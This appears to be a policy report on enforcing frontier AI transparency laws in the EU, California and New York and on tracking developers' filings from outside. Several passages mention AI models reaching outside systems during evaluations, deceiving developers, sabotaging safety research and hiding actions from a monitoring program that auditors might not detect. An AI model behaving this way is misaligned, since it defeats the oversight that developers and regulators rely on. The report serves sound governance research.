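The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so the maximum fine based on its 2026 turnover would be at least $996 million, almost a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation.

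### The first requests for information

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026, when it sent out two sets of questions. One set, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described it in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

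The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions.

Later reports did not clearly separate the two subjects. In TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gives a combined figure of more than 30 companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Euractiv's account, the most specific, gives no number for the safety questions, which perhaps only a handful of developers had to answer.

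The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months, and Regnier wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Commission suspects a provider of wrongdoing from whether it received a request.

Sources also disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives August 29, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives September 1. Both are too late, because Euractiv reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later dates probably reflect when the requests were publicized. Virkkunen posted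 about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of August 29, and the Commission confirmed the number of companies on September 1, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The Commission doesn't seem to have published the date itself, so August 24 is the best available date.

The deadline for replies is not public, although Article 91 requires every request to include one. Arab 48 reported on October 11 that the Commission was reviewing the replies, so companies had answered within 48 days.

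It is less clear what would have happened to a company that ignored the letter. According to Mätzler, the letter's title was "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, a company may decline a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq applies that distinction to AI systems, but treats requests about general-purpose models as binding from the start. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for silence, which, if true, made a careless answer to the first letter riskier than a late one.

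By October 11, the Commission had not announced any finding of a breach, but it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents. Such a request can lead to a formal investigation or end with a satisfactory answer that the public never sees.

### Can the Commission test a model itself?

Written answers have the same weakness as the filings, since the provider chooses what to describe and how. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is therefore building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission would not say which models it planned to test. The security of these environments matters as much as the tests, because models at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI reached outside systems during evaluations in 2026.

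The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose subjects include model testing, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office and the national authorities.

The same notice announces three confidential channels for tips. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can use the first to report its provider, people who work with providers can use the second, and anyone can use the third to complain about AI systems that the Office supervises. The second may be the most useful for checking a Model Report, because an engineer who ran an evaluation knows whether the company left out a bad result, while a regulator reading the report might have no reason to ask.

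### California's attorney general

No California official approves a transparency report. If a filing is false or missing, the attorney general decides whether to sue.

SB 53 gives four grounds for a civil penalty against a large developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a transparency report omitted all four required risk summaries, the attorney general might allege one violation or four, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $4 million.

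The same ban on false statements covers smaller frontier developers, including what they say about their tests, but the law's penalties do not apply to them.

A false-statement case would also be hard to win because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Even if a court thought Anthropic's August claim about the pace of its research concerned catastrophic risk, the company could argue that the wording matched its central estimate.

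The attorney general can use California's general investigative powers to subpoena records, including the unredacted reports that developers must keep for five years. But investigators first need a reason to look, which employee reports can provide. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

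### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required protections against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group could check this without inside information by comparing the framework with the model's system card.

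OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra protections only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. But it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

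The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action since, so no authority has publicly decided who was right.

The dispute shows that when companies write the rules that bind them, a developer that drafts vaguely is harder to sue than one that makes precise promises. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, not failures to follow a framework, so OpenAI couldn't escape a penalty just by showing that it had meant well. But it could argue that an unclear sentence had never required the protections. A court could discourage vague drafting by reading ambiguous safety promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

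OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute simply by publishing a clearer version of its framework before it released the model. The public would then have known which reading applied.

### New York's new office

In New York, the attorney general sues for penalties, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the filings and can write rules.

It is unclear whether the office will be ready when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers need a way to file disclosure statements from that date, and any developer could have an incident to report the same week. The office also has to decide how to divide its costs and whether to issue rules on the 72-hour deadline, such as a rule on which of the deadline's two triggers controls. It can apply the statute without those rules, but developers would then have to guess how the office interprets it.

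The department already knows how to receive urgent notices and pursue companies that file late, because a 2017 regulation requires New York's banks and insurers to report many cybersecurity incidents to it within 72 hours. Deciding whether a model deceived its developer requires different skills, so the office will need staff who can read an evaluation or an agent's logs. The public may not see any evidence of how well it does this until its annual reports begin in 2028.

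### The White House Accord's layers of control

The Trump administration has put most of the work of checking on the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
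- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the team and the auditor

Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they know the standards. They could use that month to learn a company's systems, but they would have no common standard to audit against in a report dated in January.

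An auditor can check that a control operates without judging whether it is good enough. Suppose a company's procedure requires a monitoring program to scan every agent's logs once an hour. The auditor could confirm that the scans took place even if a model had hidden its actions in a way the program couldn't detect. For the audit to be useful, the auditor would also have to try to evade the program, which requires technical skill and access to the model.

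The auditor's independence also matters, because the company selects and pays the auditor. Financial auditing has the same conflict, and after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditing has no federal equivalent. According to Crowell & Moring, California adopted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits.

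Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and a company might share nothing with the public. A company that falsely claimed to have completed an audit could still face legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's AI task force. But a company that admitted missing the December deadline would probably face only political pressure and embarrassment.

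The signatories are also competitors, and Crowell & Moring points to possible antitrust problems with their plan to meet regularly to write their own standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Government-written standards would reduce the antitrust risk, but the Accord says only that legislation may make sense "over time".

### The Schatz and Warner bill

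Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want federal officials to do the checking. Their bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before public release, according to Grube (2026) in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*. Schatz told Grube that companies should not regulate themselves. The bill has a third Democratic sponsor, Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

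Mills reports that the senators introduced the bill on September 24 and that the board could set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A developer that ignored a standard for 30 days could owe $7.5 million. The maximum federal penalty would match SB 53's after four days and exceed it after that.

The senators tried to force a vote before the autumn recess. As of October 8, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote, and the bill does not appear to have passed.

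Other federal proposals would also add outside checks, but they disagree about who should make them.

Senate leaders from both parties discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions from developers and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators also considered letting the government seek to block an unsafe model, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. Part of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, so he was unlikely to sign such a law.

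The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent organizations to judge whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at acceptable levels, which is harder than checking whether the protocols operate as written. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports.

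Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed combining the two approaches. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that under her plan, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would verify safeguards before release. Developers would have to give the testers and auditors the access they need. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

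### Verified disclosure or binding standards

In their Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues make the best case for starting with disclosure, which is that verified filings can give lawmakers better evidence for later laws. But they don't treat SB 53 as sufficient, and argue that California must also strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

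California has adopted the trust part of this approach more fully than the verification part. Companies summarize their own tests, and legislators dropped the independent audits that would have checked them. The state's new process for validating auditors could help, but it will do little if developers don't have to hire those auditors.

A coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, calls for mandatory government standards and independent audits in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). They argue that voluntary transparency lets companies decide what to disclose, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether developers follow best practices or keep their own commitments. They also want federal law to let states set stronger rules.

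The two sides agree about independent checking but differ over whether the government now knows enough to write safety standards. The coalition thinks the incidents of 2026 settled the question, whereas Singer and colleagues want to gather more evidence while the rules develop.

The coalition is right that checking a report for accuracy doesn't make the model safe. If OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for its GPT-6.2 models is accurate, SB 53 requires OpenAI to do only what its own framework prescribes. A regulator could object to an accurate report only if a standard limited dangerous abilities or required particular safeguards. But the standard would have to specify a test, and developers might train models to pass it, so regulators would need to keep revising the test.

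Either approach depends on people who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one. The Commission acknowledges in its notice that enforcement depends partly on whether member states give national authorities adequate resources. Government must also compete with AI companies for experts, and the Carnegie study's credits show how small the field is. Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI. Such moves help each side understand the other better, but a regulator that can't keep its specialists will have to rely more on what the companies tell it.

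## How filings are tracked from outside

Regulators can demand a document that a developer hasn't filed, but outsiders first have to notice that it is missing. No government publishes a complete list of the filings frontier developers owe and when each was filed. Researchers, journalists and watchdog groups can build one from release dates, legal deadlines and the documents companies publish, and several groups already maintain parts of such a list.

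### Building a register

A register of filings should start from the events that make filings due, because a list of published documents doesn't show which ones are missing. When a developer releases a model, a researcher adds a row for each required filing and then looks for the document. One release may require a transparency report in California, another in New York from January 2027, and a public summary of the training data in the EU.

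Each row needs nine fields. The filing date should be the day the document became available, which may differ from the date on its cover. The three examples below cover two Meta models and Anthropic's compliance framework.

| Field | First Meta report | Second Meta report | Anthropic framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | All covered models |
| Developer | Meta | Meta | Anthropic |
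| Legal basis | SB 53 transparency report, if training passed 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 transparency report, if training passed 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 duty to publish a materially changed framework |
| Trigger date | April 8, 2026 (launch) | July 9, 2026 (launch) | July 24, 2026 (version 2) |
| Due date | April 8 | July 9 | August 23 |
| Filing date | Uncertain | July 9, according to the report | July 24, according to the changelog |
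| Archived copy | Only a copy dated April 28 | Copy dated July 9 | Copy in a public research archive |
| Later edits | Possible | None known | None known, but three earlier versions withdrawn |
| Status | Unresolved | On time, if covered | On time, if the changelog is right |

The second row is the easiest to date because Meta (2026) dated its evaluation report July 9, and Fortune (2026) covered the model's release the same day. The dates for Anthropic come from a changelog reproduced in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). The first Meta report is harder to date.

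The status field should also allow for disputes. For example, the GPT-5.3-Codex filing would be marked "contested" because the Midas Project's complaint about it is unresolved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to clarify the framework's disputed wording in the safety report it released with the model, so someone checking only the framework for changes would have missed the clarification.

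### Why archived copies matter

On April 8, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a safety report for Muse Spark. On April 20, Williams (2026) wrote in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that the report was 158 pages long and that Meta had released it "last week". But the copy online, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated April 28.

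Meta may have published the report on launch day and revised it later, in which case it was on time. If the report first appeared in the week of April 13, it was at least five days late, assuming California's law covered the model and Meta hadn't published the required information elsewhere. A copy saved on April 8 would show which is true. The launch announcement is imperfect evidence because Meta could have edited it too.

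Researchers can save a file together with its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character almost always changes the hash, so they can check later whether the developer has replaced the file. This works best for PDFs, since a web page's code can change each time it loads even when the text stays the same.

Zhu used hashes to build an archive of the safety frameworks of 12 developers. Developers had replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but a replacement of Meta's framework in March 2025 included two material changes. One limited the framework to models that exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models, whereas the original had also covered models that match them.

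Readers can also miss changes between numbered versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments, and checked whether developers' own accounts of the revisions described what had changed. In the eight pairs with such an account, developers omitted the commitment affected, the direction of the change, or both for 252 of 392 material changes (64%). For 118 changes (30%), they didn't mention even the general kind of commitment affected. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

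OpenAI, for example, had promised to continue enabling external research and government access for model releases. The next version had only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not list the change among the 12 items in its changelog. Across all 12 pairs of versions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

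These percentages depend on difficult judgments. An AI model helped with the first round of coding, other runs and models checked it, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. After Zhu reviewed disputed cases, one figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the stricter one fell only from 67% to 64%. The stricter figure is therefore more reliable, although it counts vague announcements as failures.

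Under the strict test, 70% of weakened commitments went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The difference almost disappeared under the lenient test, which suggests that developers often mention the subject of a weakened commitment without making clear that they have weakened it.

California requires developers to justify a material change, but not to list the changes. Zhu proposes that developers list each change and its direction. A marked-up copy would largely do this. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five revisions of its scaling policy, but not of the largest revision. It has also withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework from the host site, so readers can see its description of the changes but can't check it against those versions.

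### Records of laws, models and policies

Existing databases can supply several of the register's fields. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, is useful for the legal basis. Its entry for SB 53 gives the dates when legislators proposed and enacted the law, a summary, subject tags and a copy of the text, but doesn't record whether any company has complied. According to the entry, the copy is unofficial and a second editor has yet to check the summary, so a researcher should confirm deadlines in the official text.

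The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI models, including estimates of their training compute. These estimates help identify which models the laws cover. If a developer hasn't disclosed a model's size and training data, outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from the hardware instead:

C = number of chips × peak operations per second × training time in seconds × utilization

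Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days at 40% utilization:

C = 20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU threshold but below the American one. If the estimate is too low by half, the true total is about 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is covered in California too. The register should therefore list the model as "possibly covered", as it should both Muse Spark models until someone confirms their training compute.

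Other projects track what companies promise. METR's comparison of safety policies lists the elements they share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers against 65 criteria and quotes the passages behind its scores. One quoted passage is OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for deployment decisions when it makes major releases. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so such a promise can be a legal basis for a row in the register.

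These comparisons can become outdated when a developer revises its policy. The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower logs edits, including unannounced ones, to companies' policy documents. AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, compares companies' promises with their conduct. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), Drew reported that xAI published a safety policy in August and violated it soon afterward when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

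The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI. Because companies answer the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than system cards. But reporting is voluntary, so a company that doesn't answer hasn't missed a legal deadline.

### Two scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including the data, labor and computing power used to build them. Its December 2025 edition covers 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their main models, and the index's researchers prepared reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

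Stanford HAI describes a general decline in transparency. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Among the six companies that every edition has covered, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

Scores may have changed between editions partly because the index itself changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that researchers gathered public information for the first edition in 2023, while 14 companies submitted reports for the 2024 edition. The 2025 edition combined the two approaches and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The average score could therefore fall even if no company disclosed less, so individual companies' scores are better evidence of a decline.

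The other scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and surveyed the companies, five of which replied. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and those for two areas relevant to filings.

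| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

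The index considers incident reporting and notices to governments, but a grade can't show whether a company met a particular deadline. The information-sharing grade also depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a developer could file everything on time and still lose credit for declining to do either. The evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in and the start of EU enforcement, so readers can learn little from these grades about how companies have handled either.

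### The EU's training-data summaries

The closest thing to a register of legal filings covers the training data summaries that the EU requires. Providers must publish a summary by the time they put a general-purpose model on the EU market, Slaughter and May explains. If they train the model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

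The duty to publish summaries began in August 2025, but compliance was slow. That December, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models had no meaningful summaries. Early in 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin could find summaries from only four providers, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*.

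By August 7, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. Companies may have been responding to the threat of fines, but they had also had more time to prepare, and the lab may have become better at finding the documents. The lab reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it came across some of them almost by accident.

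The lab graded 38 of the summaries on how transparent and how useful they were. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. The average grade was mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, without saying which version. None listed the specific websites it had crawled itself, although the official template calls for them.

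Deciding whether a summary is missing can require a legal judgment. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. That one summary might be enough if Sol is a version of Luna, but OpenAI owed another if the two are separate models. The lab plans to treat such cases as separate models in future assessments, which could increase its count of missing summaries even if companies change nothing.

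The lab's entry for *Muse Spark* (2026) also includes a partial filing history. It lists the dates of the model's launch (April 8), the latest update to the summary (July 8) and the lab's evaluation (July 21), and links to an archived copy. Those dates don't establish that Meta filed late, because an earlier version of the summary may have existed and Meta may have launched the model in the EU after April 8. A register would need the dates of both the first summary and the EU launch.

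The entry's notes also refer once to a different model, MAI Image 2. Trackers make mistakes too, so they should publish their corrections.

Providers post their summaries separately, so comparing them takes work. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* converts archived summaries into a dataset with one row for each piece of information disclosed, and notes that no single registry of the summaries exists. The Commission could reduce this work by requiring providers to send it a link when they publish.

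### Late, missing and thin evaluation reports

Some prominent developers released models in 2025 without timely safety reports. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card, according to Fortune (2025). The company claimed it had tested the model internally but gave no details. Stanford HAI reports that Google was significantly late in publishing its model card for Gemini 2.5 and that Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4. These releases did not violate SB 53, which was not yet in force, but they illustrate the practices the law was meant to change.

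There is less systematic evidence on delay. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) collected developers' evaluations of their own models' social effects, such as bias. Developers reported 1,302 of them (87%) when they released the model and 191 (13%) afterward. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release. The data leave out evaluations that developers never reported, so the 87% doesn't show how often developers report on time.

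A report can be on time and still omit information readers need to interpret it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard. Two analysts usually assessed each test separately, all three authors resolved disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

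Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, another eight were partly met, and seven were not met by any report. For example, no report gave a sample question, fully explained how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what evidence would disprove its conclusions. For any single test, reports met far fewer criteria. The best result for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

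Such omissions can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no improvement. But OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picked a single correct answer. When the test's creators asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a report should also state how long the company's staff had to consider the results before release, because rushed staff can misread a test. A rough number of days or a date range is enough. A register could usefully include this information, since a report published on time may describe tests that finished the night before. But STREAM measures reporting rather than safety, so a dangerous model with a thorough report could score well.

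Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so other companies' reports were probably thinner. Documentation of ordinary models is also uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90% covered architecture, performance measures and computing requirements, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Most of those models pose far less danger than a frontier model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well developers comply with frontier AI laws. Repeating Reed and colleagues' study with the 2026 system cards would better show whether SB 53 has improved reporting.

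### When the deadlines themselves change

A researcher who overwrites an old deadline can misjudge whether a filing was on time. A register should therefore keep every version of a rule, with the dates it was adopted, took effect and was replaced. Each row should refer to the version in force on its trigger date. New York's RAISE Act shows how this works.

| Date | Event | Entry in the register |
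|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2025 | Governor Hochul signs the act after agreeing to substantial amendments | Original duties, marked as likely to change |
| January 6, 2026 | A legislator introduces the amending bill | Proposed duties in a separate version |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the amendments | Original duties marked as replaced, new ones starting January 1, 2027 |

The original act would have required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amended act does not require one. A researcher whose records don't separate the two versions might later report that every developer had missed its audit.

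Official summaries can also mislead. Hochul's memo of December 2025 didn't mention the reasonable-belief trigger that is now in the law, so someone who relied on it would put some 72-hour deadlines later than they really are.

The July 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The amendments didn't change the dates for general-purpose models, so a register with a single start date for the whole Act would be wrong about at least one group.

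Governments' own deadlines can move too. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the May 2026 provisional agreement on the amendments gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision. Until such an agreement becomes law, a register should show both the current deadline and the proposed one.

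People tracking filings from outside need to take particular care with federal attempts to override state laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". His later policy framework called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws possible targets.

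The federal government could argue that a state forces companies to speak by requiring them to publish safety frameworks, or that one state's rules effectively govern a model everywhere. States can reply that they are protecting their own residents and that Congress hasn't set a competing standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. A court would have to block the law or Congress would have to override it, and neither appears to have happened to either state's filing rules. For now, a register should mark those rules as "under challenge" and leave the deadlines unchanged.

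If Congress overrode SB 53, the effect would depend on the federal law's wording. For example, a law that displaced the California rules on June 1, 2027 would presumably cancel a quarterly summary due on June 30, but might leave a developer liable for one it had failed to send by March 31. Removing all the California rows from a tracker would hide that difference.

### What outsiders can't see

Model Reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports would best fill the gaps in a register, but they are confidential. The register should mark these filings as "not observable". Recording them as missing would imply, without evidence, that companies failed to file them, and leaving them out would make the public filings look like the whole record.

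Officials sometimes reveal only some details of a filing. For example, the Commission confirmed OpenAI's report on the German wiki but not the date it was filed, so a researcher can record that OpenAI filed the report without claiming that it was on time.

Confidential filings can greatly affect estimates of how often developers file on time. Suppose outsiders find that developers submitted 18 of 20 public documents on time, or 90%. If another 30 filings were confidential, the true rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. It is also unclear whether the public rate is more likely to be too high or too low. Companies may take more care with documents that customers and journalists will check, but they may be just as careful with a regulator that can fine them.

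A register of incidents can make the more open companies look worse. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the known cases in 2026 partly because they disclosed some of them. A company that never reviews its models' logs would have fewer entries, even if its models had behaved just as badly. Coverage is also uneven. The AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, so a tracker based on EU summaries gives little information about how Chinese developers operate.

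Outsiders also can't check whether a confidential filing is accurate. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could therefore understate the risks of an internal model. But the paper considers the incentives to mislead weak, because a false written account could be used against the company later. That deterrent depends on someone eventually discovering the truth. The paper also suggests that developers publish redacted material from their quarterly summaries, which would take less work than writing a new report.

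Independent assessments provide another partial view. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could publish without their approval. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the published report left out some supporting context and didn't mark every omission. So readers can't always tell which conclusions rest on evidence they haven't seen.

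Regulators could make outside tracking much more reliable without releasing the filings themselves by publishing a receipt for each one with the developer's name, document type, due date and arrival date. New York's planned list of developers that have filed disclosure statements is a small step in this direction. Receipts for incident reports might reveal an investigation or alert an attacker, so an agency could publish those after a delay.

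## Measuring whether governance keeps pace with AI

A researcher can use a register of filings to check whether developers submit the required reports and to measure how much AI changes between them. Coverage, lateness, detection delay and capture describe the reporting system. A fifth indicator, capability growth between filings, compares the pace of reporting with the pace of AI development.

### Coverage and lateness

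Coverage is the share of required reports that developers have filed:

coverage = required reports filed ÷ reports due

In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found 39 of the EU's training-data summaries and thought another 20 were missing. By that count, coverage was 66% (39 of 59).

Coverage depends on the law's scope as well as on developers' conduct. Suppose 12 models exceed the EU's compute threshold and four of them also exceed California's. If developers publish a transparency report on each of those four, coverage in California is 100%, although the state requires nothing on the other eight.

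Lateness is the number of days between the deadline and the filing:

lateness = filing date − due date

Anthropic published its revised compliance framework on July 24, 2026, 30 days before the deadline, so its lateness was −30 days. Early filings like this can hide late ones in an average. If a developer makes five filings with lateness of −30, 0, 0, 2 and 45 days, the mean is 3.4 days, but it rises to 9.4 days if the early filing counts as zero. Counting early filings as zero is fairer, because publishing a framework early doesn't make up for sending an incident report 45 days late.

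A missing report has no filing date, so a researcher should count the days since it was due. Otherwise a developer could improve its average delay by never filing its most overdue reports. Comparing the delay with the time allowed also helps. A three-day delay doubles the time taken to file an incident report due within 72 hours but makes little difference to a quarterly summary.

### Detection delay and capture

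Detection delay measures how long an incident goes unnoticed:

detection delay = discovery date − occurrence date

OpenAI took nine days to connect its models to the Hugging Face break-in. For Anthropic's false police tip, the delay was 69 days, based on the dates assumed earlier.

Recent incidents will always seem to have been detected quickly, because the ones detected slowly aren't in the data yet. On December 5, 2026, a researcher could know about an incident from November 5 only if someone had found it within 30 days. For a fairer comparison, researchers could wait six months after each quarter ends, then calculate the share of that quarter's known incidents that developers had found within 30 days.

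Capture measures how well the legal definitions fit what actually goes wrong:

capture = known incidents that a legal duty covered ÷ all known incidents

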